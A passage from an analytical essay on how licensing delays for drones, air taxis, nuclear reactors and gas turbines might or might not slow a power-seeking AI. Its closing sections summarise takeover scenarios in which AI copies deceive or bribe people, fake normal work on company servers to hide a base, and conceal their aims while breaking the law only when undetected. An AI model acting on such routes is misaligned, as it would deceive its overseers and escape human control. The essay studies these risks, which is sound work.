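Later applicants have an easier time because the FAA can reuse its reasoning. Amazon Prime Air (2019) cited Wing's exemption as a precedent in its petition and got its own certificate the following year. UPS's drone subsidiary asked in September 2020 to use pilots without commercial licences, and the FAA agreed on 27 April 2021, according to the aviation news service AIN (2021). When Wing asked to fly without observers, the FAA gave it essentially the same exemption it had given UPS's subsidiary and two other companies, with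 some changes to the conditions, according to Revolution.Aero's *Wing granted BVLOS authorisation by FAA*.

The FAA's limit on how many drones one person may supervise would matter a good deal to an AI company. In Christiansburg, Wing had permission for two drones per pilot and applied to raise that to eight, according to the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision*. At eight per pilot, a company with 1,000 drones in the air would need 125 pilots on duty, however well its software flies them.

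### Part 108: the unfinished rule for flying beyond sight

In August 2025 the FAA proposed replacing much of this case-by-case work with one general rule, Part 108, and received more than a million comments (FAA, 2025). The rule would cover delivery, farming, surveying and similar work beyond the pilot's sight, below 400 feet and at no more than 87 knots, or about 100 miles an hour (Flying, *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*). It would not allow drones to carry people (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*, 2025).

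Under the proposed Part 108, operators would need one of two approvals. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes a permit for lower-risk work with small fleets, which the FAA "could issue promptly", and a certificate for larger or heavier operations, which it would review thoroughly. The fact sheet gives no number of days for either, so there is no published review period to compare with the OCC's 120 days. The FAA would also have to approve the area where each operator flies, and it would still decide case by case how many drones one person may handle.

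The biggest saving would be on the aircraft. Drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds when loaded could fly without a traditional airworthiness certificate if their makers declared that the drones met standards agreed by the industry and accepted by the FAA. The people in charge would not need pilot's certificates. A company with a certificate would name an operations supervisor and flight coordinators who could step in if something went wrong, and the Transportation Security Administration would check them, in some cases against watchlists and criminal records. It would look only for disqualifying facts in a person's past, as the FBI does when it checks laboratory staff.

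The FAA's Part 108 drone rule was still not final in early December 2026, though an executive order had set a target of 1 February. Officials blamed the missed target on the long government shutdown and a second round of comments, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that the second round concerned which aircraft must give way, the subject of more than half of the first comments. Small planes that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to yield to drones, which many of their pilots dislike. Congress had set a deadline of 7 December. Days before it, the White House office that reviews regulations still had the text it received on 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

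A senior transport official told the industry in July to expect a rule much like the proposal. If so, some operators could be worse off at first. DLA Piper (2025) reports complaints that the proposal would end new Part 107 waivers for flying beyond the pilot's sight without giving companies that already have one a clear way to move to the new system. Drone companies wanted a quick decision as much as a lenient one. The head of Zipline, another delivery firm, said the surest way to stop private investment was to leave investors unsure of the rules.

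### Joby's air taxi

Joby, founded in 2009, has built an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, flies like a plane and carries a pilot and four passengers. The aircraft needs a type certificate, the FAA's finding that a design is safe, before it can carry paying passengers in ordinary American service. No existing standards fitted this kind of aircraft, so Joby and the FAA had to agree on a customised set before they could test against it (Gulf News, *Joby, Archer ramp up air taxi certification, production drive*).

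Certification has five stages. In the first three, the company and the FAA agree on the safety standards, how the company will prove that it meets each one, and detailed test plans. The company does the tests and analysis in stage four, and FAA pilots must fly the finished aircraft before the FAA can issue the certificate. Archer, a rival founded in 2018, got the FAA to accept its methods of proof only in January 2026.

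Joby estimated that by the end of February 2026 it had done 80% of its work on stage four and the FAA had done 73%, according to Barchart's *As Joby Aviation Approaches FAA Certification*. By 30 October its estimates were 83% and 78%, according to Asianet Newsable's *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat*. Joby had also begun stage five and completed some tests that count towards the certificate. If the FAA continued at five points every eight months, its remaining 22 points would take almost three years. It will probably take less time than that, because progress is uneven. Joby reported a rise of 18 points in the last three months of 2025.

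In July Joby still hoped to start commercial flights by the end of the year, according to Aviation Week's *Joby 'On Track' For Commercial Flights By Year-End*. It planned to carry its first paying passengers in Dubai, under a different regulator, and to start American service after certification. A federal pilot programme lets it begin early operations in ten states, which should give it experience, but it still needs a type certificate.

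Delay is expensive for a company in this position. Joby expected to use $385–415 million of cash in the second half of 2026, or more than $60 million a month, though some of that pays for factories it would need anyway. Better software could shorten the analysis and find design faults earlier, but it would do little to speed up the physical tests, and FAA pilots would still have to fly the aircraft. A regulator can also shorten the wait by changing the standards. In 2026 the FAA moved towards performance-based standards and issued guidance on combining existing ones for unusual aircraft. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warned that these steps might not immediately allow the commercial flights that manufacturers want.

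### Why buying Blade did not help with the aircraft

In 2025 Joby bought Blade's passenger business, which sells helicopter seats to people who want to avoid New York's traffic. The business brought in most of Joby's $55 million of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and carried more than 44,000 passengers, while Joby's own aircraft was still in testing.

Joby gained hardly any permission to fly when it bought Blade's passenger business. Blade has mostly arranged flights on aircraft that other certified companies operate, and those companies kept their certificates and their responsibility for safety. Joby got the customers, the brand and the passenger lounges. It already had its own air carrier certificate, which it obtained in 2022 using an ordinary small propeller plane.

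If Joby had instead bought the shares of one of the helicopter operators, that company would have kept its certificate. Buying a small charter carrier involves no review comparable to a bank's change-of-control review. The carrier must have a qualified director of operations, chief pilot and director of maintenance, and must tell the FAA when they change. US citizens must also control it and hold at least 75% of the voting shares. A buyer who keeps the staff and aircraft can therefore start operating immediately and avoid a queue of perhaps two years.

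Buying a certified carrier helps much less if the buyer's aircraft is new. Xwing, a company working on autonomous flight, owned a certified carrier called San Antonio Air Charter and wanted to add a Cessna cargo plane that it had converted to fly itself. It still had to ask the FAA for an exemption, and the FAA asked for public comment, even though a pilot on board would be able to switch the system off (AIN, 2021). An operator's certificate shows that a company can run flights safely, but not that a new aircraft is safe to fly. A type certificate covers one design, much as a drug approval covers one product, so Joby could avoid the wait only by buying a design that was already approved, and it would still have to certify its own aircraft.

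### Flying, and flying openly at scale

Most of this section concerns lawful business. Shops sell small drones without asking for a pilot's certificate, and the drones fly without one. The FAA can fine operators up to $75,000 for each violation, but only if it finds them. The remote pilot certificate, the waivers and much of the proposed Part 108 therefore rely on penalties for enforcement. If an AI's human helpers ignored the rules, it would be limited by how many drones they could buy, charge and launch, how much each could carry and how far, and how soon the police noticed.

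A large business would find it harder to operate without a licence. An airline needs airports, mechanics, lenders and insurers, and corporate customers may ask for its certificate before they book. An insurer may refuse to pay for a crash on an unlicensed flight, so few owners would want to risk an expensive aircraft on one. A drone delivery company needs shops as partners and landlords who will let it put launch sites in car parks. It also has to fly the same routes every day over people who can complain about the noise. Suppliers and partners help enforce these licences by refusing to work with unlicensed operators, though less firmly than a rocket company could for a satellite, because a plane can take off without one.

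Licences also do little to stop a company from testing aircraft or selling them to the armed forces, which approve their own aircraft. Amazon flew four models of its drone on experimental certificates before it could make paid deliveries with them. In the third quarter of 2026, a converted Joby plane made what the company called the first fully autonomous flight of a civilian aircraft across the United States. Joby's autonomy contracts with the Air Force grew to nearly $37 million in the same quarter. A company can therefore have working autonomous aircraft years before the FAA lets it sell rides in them.

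The licences keep a newcomer from quickly running its own airline, selling flights in a new kind of passenger aircraft, or openly operating thousands of delivery drones over American cities. An AI that wanted to control such a fleet itself would probably need a year or more to get approval for the first city, and then new approvals for others. If it only wanted to move goods or people, it could pay a courier or charter a plane without needing a certificate, but the courier or charter firm would control the aircraft and could refuse further bookings.

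## Powering a data centre: a reactor permit and xAI's gas turbines

An AI data centre can use as much electricity as a city. The AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, plans to install about 860,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, and each rack draws roughly 130 kilowatts. The racks alone would therefore need about 1,550 megawatts, more than the largest American reactor produces.

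A company doesn't need a licence to use that much electricity, but it usually needs permission to generate its own. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, while state and local regulators issue most air permits for gas-fired plants under the federal Clean Air Act. A developer can also buy an existing plant, sign a contract with the owner of one, or wait for the local utility to provide a bigger connection.

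TerraPower, which Bill Gates backs, got a construction permit from the NRC for a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, 711 days after applying. xAI set up gas turbines on trailers, treated them as temporary equipment that needed no permit, and had hundreds of megawatts of capacity within months.

### Kemmerer's construction permit

The Kemmerer reactor will use liquid sodium instead of water as its coolant and will produce 345 megawatts of electricity. It will store some of its heat in molten salt, so the plant can deliver up to 500 megawatts when demand is high.

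TerraPower chose a procedure that requires a construction permit first and an operating licence later. The construction permit is like a bank's conditional approval, except that the remaining work takes years.

| Step | Date | Days since filing |
|---|---|---|
| TerraPower files the application | 28 March 2024 | 0 |
| NRC accepts it for review | 21 May 2024 | 54 |
| Staff finish the environmental review | October 2025 | About 570 |
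| NRC announces the final safety evaluation | 1 December 2025 | 613 |
| Commissioners authorise the permit | 4 March 2026 | 706 |
| Staff issue the permit | 9 March 2026 | 711 |
| TerraPower expects to finish building | By 28 February 2031 | 2,528 |

Most of these dates come from the NRC's *TerraPower, LLC -- Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 Application*, which also describes the safety review. Staff drafted their evaluation by February 2025 and listed the gaps in TerraPower's information. In August they sent a fuller version to NRC managers, lawyers and a committee of outside reactor experts. The environmental review took place at the same time.

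The NRC finished its review in 18 months instead of the planned 27, according to *Feds greenlight TerraPower nuclear construction in southwest Wyoming* (Tan, 2026). The 18 months seem to run from the start of the formal review to the safety evaluation. They leave out the 54-day acceptance check and the 98 days between the evaluation and the permit. TerraPower waited more than 23 months in all.

Even that count leaves out the preparation. The Energy Department picked TerraPower for a demonstration programme in 2020 and offered up to $2 billion towards the project. The company spent years talking to the NRC before it filed 14,000 pages, according to POWER magazine's *A Historic First* (2026). AI could greatly shorten the writing, but TerraPower also had to choose a site and work out which safety rules suited this kind of reactor.

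The NRC found that TerraPower's subsidiary had the money and technical ability to build the reactor, and that the permit would not harm national defence or public safety (*Kemmerer Power Station, Unit 1; Construction Permit and Record of Decision*, 2026). It also granted four exemptions from existing rules, including one on financial qualifications. The commissioners stressed that they had not approved the final design.

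Tan reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the nuclear industry, has doubts about the safety of sodium as a coolant and about the pace of the review. In response to general worry about accidents, the NRC said the sodium is at low pressure, so there is little force to spread radioactive material if something breaks. The NRC has yet to review the design that TerraPower will build.

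### Five more years

TerraPower broke ground in June 2024, 21 months before it got the permit. It could do this because the NRC regulates only the nuclear part of the plant. The company separated the reactor from the salt tanks and turbines, and its chief executive, Chris Levesque, told POWER magazine that this put about two-thirds of the plant under Wyoming's supervision. Other applicants could copy this design, which lets a builder do non-nuclear construction during the federal review.

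TerraPower announced the official start of construction in April 2026. Its lead contractor, Bechtel, left the project in September (World Nuclear News, *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026), after the two companies failed to agree terms for the next phase. TerraPower said it would keep to its schedule and still expected to start supplying power in 2031 (Bleizeffer, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*, 2026). Three weeks later, it had not named a replacement. Kemmerer's plans to house as many as 1,600 construction workers were also uncertain (Meadows, *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo*, 2026).

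TerraPower still needs an operating licence. To get it, the company must send the NRC a final safety report on the plant as built, and the NRC must find that the plant can run safely. According to POWER magazine, TerraPower plans to apply after it finishes building. If it waited until the end of February 2031 to apply and the NRC took 18 months, the plant would open around the end of August 2032. The company can therefore meet its 2031 date only if the review overlaps with construction or is very quick.

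On TerraPower's schedule, the wait for a construction permit is 28% of the time between filing and the end of construction. If the NRC had approved the permit on the day of filing, TerraPower would still have needed about five years to build the plant.

Britain's regulator took longer than the NRC, but it was reviewing a much larger plant. The developers of Sizewell C, on the Suffolk coast, applied for a nuclear site licence in 2020 and received it in May 2024.

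### The 18-month limit

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, that told the NRC to speed up. The order set two separate 18-month limits. It gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules, and the new rules must require the NRC to decide on any application to build and operate a reactor within 18 months of "the first required step in the regulatory process".

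The order enforces this deadline by capping the fees the NRC can recover from applicants. The NRC charges by the hour for its reviews, so it will lose income if a review is slow. But the order does not automatically approve an application when the NRC misses the deadline, whereas the law does for some stablecoin issuers.

Kemmerer's application would have missed the limit, because its permit took more than 21 months even counting from the day the NRC accepted the application. Two later applicants got permits faster. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, applied in May 2025 to build a small reactor at Clinch River and had a permit by the end of September 2026, about 16 months later (World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026)). Dow and the reactor company X-energy applied at the end of March 2025 to build four small reactors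 beside a chemical works in Texas and had a permit by 10 November 2026, about 19 months later (World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026)).

The order is only part of the reason for this. Congress had passed laws in 2019 and 2024 to modernise the NRC, and staff were already learning from earlier reviews. POWER magazine reports that in 2024 the NRC reviewed a second Kairos Power test reactor with 60% less staff effort than the first, because staff could reuse much of their earlier work. A company that wants ten identical reactors should therefore wait much less for the tenth than for the first.

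The NRC's new licensing framework, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026). Applicants may choose it instead of the older rules. It applies to any reactor technology and lets developers complete licensing in stages. The NRC did not propose a broader overhaul of its reactor rules until September 2026, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. That left two months before the deadline for finishing the rewrite.

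The NRC also changed its hearings, in which opponents can challenge an application before judges. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the new rule, published on 3 November, divides cases into three tracks, and the NRC expects to finish the slower two in roughly 11 to 13.5 months. The NRC dropped a proposal to limit which non-lawyers may represent opponents. Nobody contested Kemmerer's permit at the final hearing, so the new rule would have saved little time there.

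Whether the NRC can keep up this pace depends on its staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency was losing its most senior and experienced people and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*.

### Four test reactors by 4 July

A company that only wants to test a reactor can avoid the NRC for a while, because the Energy Department can authorise test reactors under its own powers. A second executive order from May 2025 told the department to approve at least three that would reach *criticality* by 4 July 2026.

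Criticality is the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. Physicists describe it with a number k, the ratio of the fissions in one generation to those in the generation before:

$$k = \frac{\text{fissions in one generation}}{\text{fissions in the previous generation}}$$

If k is below 1, the reaction dies out unless an outside source supplies neutrons. At k = 1 it continues at a steady rate, which can be so low that the reactor produces almost no heat.

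| Company and reactor | Place | Critical on |
|---|---|---|
| Antares Nuclear, Mark-0 | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June 2026 |
| Valar Atomics, Ward 250 | Utah | 18 June 2026 |
| Deployable Energy, Unity | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June 2026 |
| Aalo Atomics, Aalo-X test reactor | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July 2026 |

The Department of Energy (2026) counted the goal as met when Unity went critical, and Aalo's reactor became the fourth to do so at 12.20 a.m. on 4 July. POWER magazine's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026) gives the dates. Aalo had broken ground eight months earlier, and Valar's site was empty nine months before its reactor went critical.

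These are very fast times, but the reactors are not yet power plants. Valar's had an initial test rating of 100 kilowatts of heat, according to POWER magazine's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026). Even if all of that heat became electricity, it would not power one rack of Nvidia's chips. Valar had hoped to be producing power by 4 July and was still raising the reactor's output. Aalo's planned design would produce 10 megawatts of electricity, so Colossus 2's chips would need about 155 such reactors.

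None of these companies can sell electricity from a commercial reactor until the NRC licenses it. Aalo says it wants to power data centres, and its chief executive acknowledged that it needs the NRC's permission first. The pilot may still shorten the wait for a licence, because in October 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that lets applicants reuse analysis and test data from Energy Department and military demonstration reactors. It published guidance on the rule on 23 November (The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026)).

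Opponents told the NRC that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, partly because some of the data might be classified. They also feared lower safety standards. The NRC answered that it would still review each application independently, and it added a passage to the rule confirming that the standards had not changed. That is a reasonable answer to concerns about the rule's wording, but critics may be right to worry about practice, since a reviewer with less time will be tempted to trust another department's conclusion.

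### Buying a reactor, or just its electricity

A company that wants nuclear power sooner can buy a plant that is already running. The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to transfer a reactor licence, or control of the company that holds it, without the NRC's written consent. The NRC checks whether the new owner can pay for the plant and run it safely, and whether it is under foreign control, which the Act mostly prohibits.

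In March 2023 the Texas power company Vistra agreed to buy Energy Harbor, which owned four reactors in Ohio and Pennsylvania. The companies applied to the NRC in April and had its consent by the end of September, between five and six months later. They closed the deal on 1 March 2024, after the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the wholesale electricity trade, also approved it.

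Vistra got about 4,000 megawatts of working reactors less than a year after signing, while TerraPower waited twice as long for permission to start building a 345-megawatt reactor. But Vistra already ran a nuclear plant in Texas, and it paid more than $3 billion. Owners seldom sell reactors, and a software company with no nuclear staff would have to keep the seller's operators. The 2025 order also requires the NRC to set fixed deadlines for licence transfers.

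Buying only the electricity is simpler. In September 2024 Microsoft signed a 20-year contract with Constellation, the biggest American owner of reactors, for the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that Constellation planned to restart. Microsoft needs no nuclear licence, though Constellation needs the NRC's approval before it can restart the reactor.

Other regulators can object to such contracts when the data centre connects directly to the plant. In November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected an agreement that would have let an Amazon data centre take more power straight from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In June 2025 Amazon and the plant's owner announced a larger contract that would deliver the power through the grid. The customer also depends on the plant's owner, who could stop supplying it, just as a partner bank can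 close an account.

It is hard to run a reactor without a licence, because a reactor needs enriched uranium and fuel companies may deliver that only to someone licensed to hold it. Radiant, which is developing one-megawatt reactors, applied for a licence to receive and prepare fuel in Tennessee, and the NRC accepted the application on 1 May 2026. By 23 November the NRC had finished its environmental assessment but had not granted the licence. Radiant will need further permission to put fuel in a reactor there.

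Checks on applicants for licences for other radioactive material have sometimes failed. The Government Accountability Office has obtained licences for fictitious firms, and the NRC then tightened its checks on new applicants and retrained the staff who review them.

### Turbines in Memphis

xAI took a quicker route at its first data centre in Memphis, Colossus 1, which opened in the summer of 2024. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a group of environmental lawyers, says they were running from that summer.

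Gas turbines emit fine particles, formaldehyde, and nitrogen oxides that help form smog. Under the Clean Air Act, a company normally needs a permit before it builds a plant that could emit large amounts of these pollutants, and the permit limits the plant's emissions. For the largest new sources in areas that meet air standards, the Act gives the regulator a year to decide after receiving a complete application.

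xAI argued that its turbines needed no permit because they were temporary, and the county health department accepted that equipment staying in one place for less than 364 days was exempt. The law centre and the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, argued that the exemption was for small mobile engines, and that a power station did not become mobile because its turbines sat on trailers.

In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to keep 15 turbines. The Shelby County Health Department granted the permit, for about 247 megawatts, on 2 July 2025. The site had run as many as 35 turbines, and xAI removed the other 20, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

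The law centre put the capacity of all 35 turbines at about 420 megawatts. Memphis's mayor said in spring 2025 that only 15 were running, but the law centre published thermal images that appeared to show heat coming from 33. Either way, xAI had power for about a year before it had a permit, and the six months of formal review did not delay it because it kept running turbines while it waited.

In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency issued new emission standards for gas turbines, with looser limits for turbines that stay at a site for up to 24 months. But the agency declined to treat portable turbines as "nonroad engines", which are exempt from the permit rules for power plants. That weakened the argument xAI had relied on in Memphis, though by then its remaining turbines there had a permit.

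### The larger plant at Southaven

By then xAI had repeated the approach on a larger scale. Colossus 2 gets power from a site in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile across the state line.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Mississippi's environmental regulator writes that it understands the turbines will be mobile and temporary |
| August–December 2025 | xAI installs turbines, according to the NAACP's complaint |
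| 10 March 2026 | The regulator approves a permit for 41 permanent turbines |
| 14 April 2026 | The NAACP sues |
| June 2026 | The Justice Department asks to join the case and have it dismissed |
| August 2026 | xAI says it will replace the unpermitted turbines with a permitted plant, which could take at least a year |
| 19 October 2026 | The judge lets the department join but refuses to dismiss the case |
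| 30 October 2026 | The judge refuses xAI's own request to dismiss it |

The NAACP's complaint listed at least 27 turbines on the site on 7 April 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). xAI kept adding turbines after the NAACP sued, reaching 59 in July, according to Tom's Hardware, and 69 in October, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

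The March permit covers the permanent turbines, not the ones on trailers. Hundreds of residents attended public hearings about it, all opposed. According to HNGN's *Elon Musk's AI Company xAI to Build Power Plant in Southaven* (2026), the regulator said the draft met "all legal and technical requirements", while the law centre said the state was more interested in speed than in a thorough review. One resident said he had struggled with the turbines' noise for months.

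xAI's defence is stronger than it may look. The state regulator told it that the trailer-mounted turbines needed no permit for up to 12 months, and still says they comply with state rules. A company that asks the responsible agency and gets a clear answer has behaved quite differently from Swarm, which launched its satellites after the FCC had refused. The NAACP answers that the Clean Air Act is federal law, and that a state cannot waive it by calling a power plant mobile.

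On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's reading, finding that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's plan for applying the Act. She also rejected xAI's arguments that the NAACP had no right to sue and that letting private citizens enforce the Act was unconstitutional. The case can now go ahead, though xAI can still contest the facts and appeal.

The Justice Department had argued that only the federal government could decide whether to continue such a case. It called Colossus 2 a matter of national security because the Pentagon and other agencies rely on AI tools. Mississippi Today reports that Grok, xAI's chatbot, has helped launch missiles during the conflict with Iran. Judge Brown found nothing in the Act that lets the government end a citizen's lawsuit on its own. She wrote that Congress meant to let people sue even when officials decline to enforce the law.

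The amount of pollution is also in dispute. The complaint estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The NAACP now puts the figure for the larger plant at more than 5,000 tons, along with more than 47 tons of formaldehyde. The court has not ruled on these estimates.

### What xAI gained by not waiting

By the NAACP's count, xAI had at least 495 megawatts of gas turbines at Southaven about eight months after it began installing them. That is more than Kemmerer's reactor will produce in steady operation from 2031. At 130 kilowatts a rack, the turbines could run roughly 270,000 GB300 chips, not counting the power for cooling.

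By 30 October 2026 some turbines may have been on the site for 455 days, and no court had ordered xAI to turn any of them off. The NAACP had asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continues, but Judge Brown had not yet ruled. The state had let xAI keep some of them for five months beyond the original 12 months.

The possible fines would be large for most companies but perhaps not for xAI. The Clean Air Act allows penalties of up to about $124,000 a day for each violation. If the court counted one violation a day for all 455 days, the maximum would be about $56 million. Counting each of the 27 turbines separately would raise it to about $1.5 billion, but that figure is too high because xAI did not install them all on the first day. IBTimes UK reports that xAI has announced a $20 billion investment at Southaven. A company that expects to earn more from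 a year of extra computing than it could lose in court has little reason to wait, unless it fears an order to shut down.

Most of the remaining delay came from the permanent turbines, which already had their permits but were late, so the state extended the temporary period. A developer can now wait longer for turbines than for a permit. The Vanguard USA cites a report from Oak Ridge, a government laboratory, that puts the wait for some large gas turbines at more than five years. SpaceX has begun making turbine blades itself to speed up production, according to Tom's Hardware.

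Suppliers did little to enforce the air permit. A turbine can run without one, and the company that hires it out has no strong reason to ask for a permit when the state has said none is necessary. The regulator knew about the plan before the turbines arrived, and once they were there, neighbours could hear them and photographers could count them from the air. Supervisors failed to notice problems at Farmington State Bank and in Reedley for months or years, whereas in Southaven the state and federal governments knew what was happening and supported the company.

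An AI seeking power could not easily build a 495-megawatt plant in secret, and it would need a company, land, a gas supply and many workers. The task would be much easier inside a company that already had these and whose government wanted the plant to run. The AI could also rent computers from a cloud company without permission from an energy regulator, because someone else has already arranged the power.

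## Would approval delays hold back an AI that seeks power?

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether slow approvals would hold back an AI that sought power. Some expect safety rules and cautious institutions to keep AI to roughly the pace of earlier technologies. In most takeover scenarios, which describe step by step how AI systems could escape human control, the AI avoids the wait or a government abolishes it. Apart from any delay, licences might also help because an applicant has to tell an official who it is and what it plans to do.

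### The argument that delays would bind

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society slowly. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and firms to use the products. Methods may improve very quickly, but products spread slowly, above all in work where mistakes are dangerous, which they say already has "extremely strong safety-related speed limits". Regulators enforce many of these limits, as the FDA does for medical devices.

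Other limits come from the work itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they had to learn on real roads, and safety limited how fast companies could expand each round of driving. A hospital program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A regulator that insists on evidence from real use can catch such errors, but collecting that evidence takes time.

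Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to takeover. They accept that AI will probably keep growing more capable, but think people can stop capable systems from gaining much power, meaning the ability to change the world around them. A company will want to see an AI do minor jobs reliably before trusting it with important ones. If a robot stole paperclips from a shop because it was told to fetch them quickly, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. Financial controls and safety regulation would add "multiple layers of protection".

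Other critics of takeover scenarios put more weight on how hard it is to make things. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production. An AI that wanted new weapons would need materials, test results and skilled workers, and it couldn't get any of these just by thinking faster. If it hired people to help, a government could freeze the accounts it paid them from.

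Narayanan and Kapoor later limited their argument about slow adoption to the labour market. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their account of jobs but not their optimism about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Against attackers they rely on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. They had human attackers in mind, but they had written in their first essay that the same defences should protect against an AI that acts against its developer's or user's intentions. So even they do not claim that waiting times alone would stop an AI that ignores the rules.

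### The argument that an AI would not have to wait

Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022, assumes AI systems no cleverer than people. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies would need a base that humans could not switch off. They might deceive, threaten or persuade people into renting servers and buying property for them. The base "would officially be human property", so the authorities might find it very hard to detect. Alternatively, the copies could fake their normal work on a company's servers and use those servers as the base.

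The AIs would need almost no licences at this early stage, since anyone can rent servers, lease a building or trade their own money. The later stages, in which they build factories and military equipment, would be harder to hide and would need more permissions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, has described a faster route, in which an AI with internet access orders what it needs from online suppliers and bribes or persuades an unwitting person to do the physical work. He expects the world economy to stay on its usual path until the takeover, because the AI would not be working through the economy. On this view, slow approvals would not hold the AI back. He has mocked the FDA for moving slowly during Covid, which is a little unfair because the agency authorised the first vaccine in 21 days.

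*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, pays more attention to regulation. In one of its two endings, an American company builds an AI called Agent-5 that hides its real aims. By mid-2028 Agent-5 is producing new medicines every week, and they move at "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow) speed through the FDA". At about the same time, the United States and China set up special zones for new factories and laboratories "where AI acts as central planner and red tape is waived". By the end of that year the zones make a million robots a month. In this scenario, drug approval still causes delays but factory permits no longer do, because both governments want the factories for a military build-up.

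Agent-5 seldom breaks the law in this story, and does so only when it is extremely sure it won't get caught. It prefers to work through existing politicians and officials, whom it advises every day. AI 2027 adds that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, explained some of its reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI becomes superintelligent inside existing data centres by finding better ways to use their computers. It faces building times and regulations only afterwards, when it is already far more capable than any official. Sceptics expect AI to improve gradually, because each advance needs more chips and factories, which take time to build and approve.

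Alexander then predicts that the AIs would get government support. If China were close behind, he argues, delaying automation by more than a year or so would be "slow-motion national suicide". The AIs could buy factories, since OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all the American car companies except Tesla combined. A government could also give them some desert to fill with factories "without worrying about the normal human regulations". Alexander concedes that these desert zones could not hold everything, because the first robots would probably come from existing car plants in ordinary cities. He also doubts the scenario's speed. During the Second World War, Ford's Willow Run factory was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government asked for it, while the scenario has AI make a similar change in one year.

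### Licences as a way of finding out

A licence might be useful even if the review took a day. Biber and Ruhl value permits partly because an agency learns through them who is doing what and where, and Kraakman's gatekeepers can refuse to cooperate once they have that information. For AI, the argument is that requiring a founder to name the owners, the managers, the plan and the source of the money gives an official several chances to notice something wrong. The official can then refuse the licence or send an inspector later.

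Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations would identify buyers without making most of them wait. They want sellers to screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully and someone to track who gets access to dangerous materials. They also think the threat of losing a licence keeps self-driving car companies careful, and that Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo in large part because it lost its licence.

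A long wait for approval does not always bring close scrutiny. While an applicant for permission to fly for hire waits in the FAA's queue, inspectors learn little about it. The buyer of a small bank may wait a much shorter time, but regulators spend that time examining the buyer. The FAA's queue is therefore the better safeguard only if delay protects us more than scrutiny does. The new owner of an approved drug faces neither, since the FDA does not assess the buyer.

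### Does the AI need customers, or a large operation?

The delays in the eight cases fall mainly on those who sell to the public or operate on a large scale. Someone who only moves their own money, or makes a compound to do harm, hardly has to wait.

Approval delays are therefore a good obstacle to an AI that gains power as companies do, by selling to millions of customers. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly have this kind of growth in mind, and cases such as Joby's air taxi support their view. The AIs Karnofsky describes need far less at first, since he thinks "a relatively modest amount of property safe from shutdown" could house a huge number of them.

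Sceptics of fast manufacturing can fairly reply that taking power by force would eventually need large quantities of equipment. At that point, construction would probably cause more delay than permits, as TerraPower expects for its reactor.

The approval rules that slow the spread of AI products would also slow some defences against an AI seeking power, unless regulators prepared a faster route for those defences in advance. For example, if an AI or its helpers released a new disease without seeking approval, vaccine makers would still have to run trials and apply for authorisation.

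### Does its operator already hold the licence?

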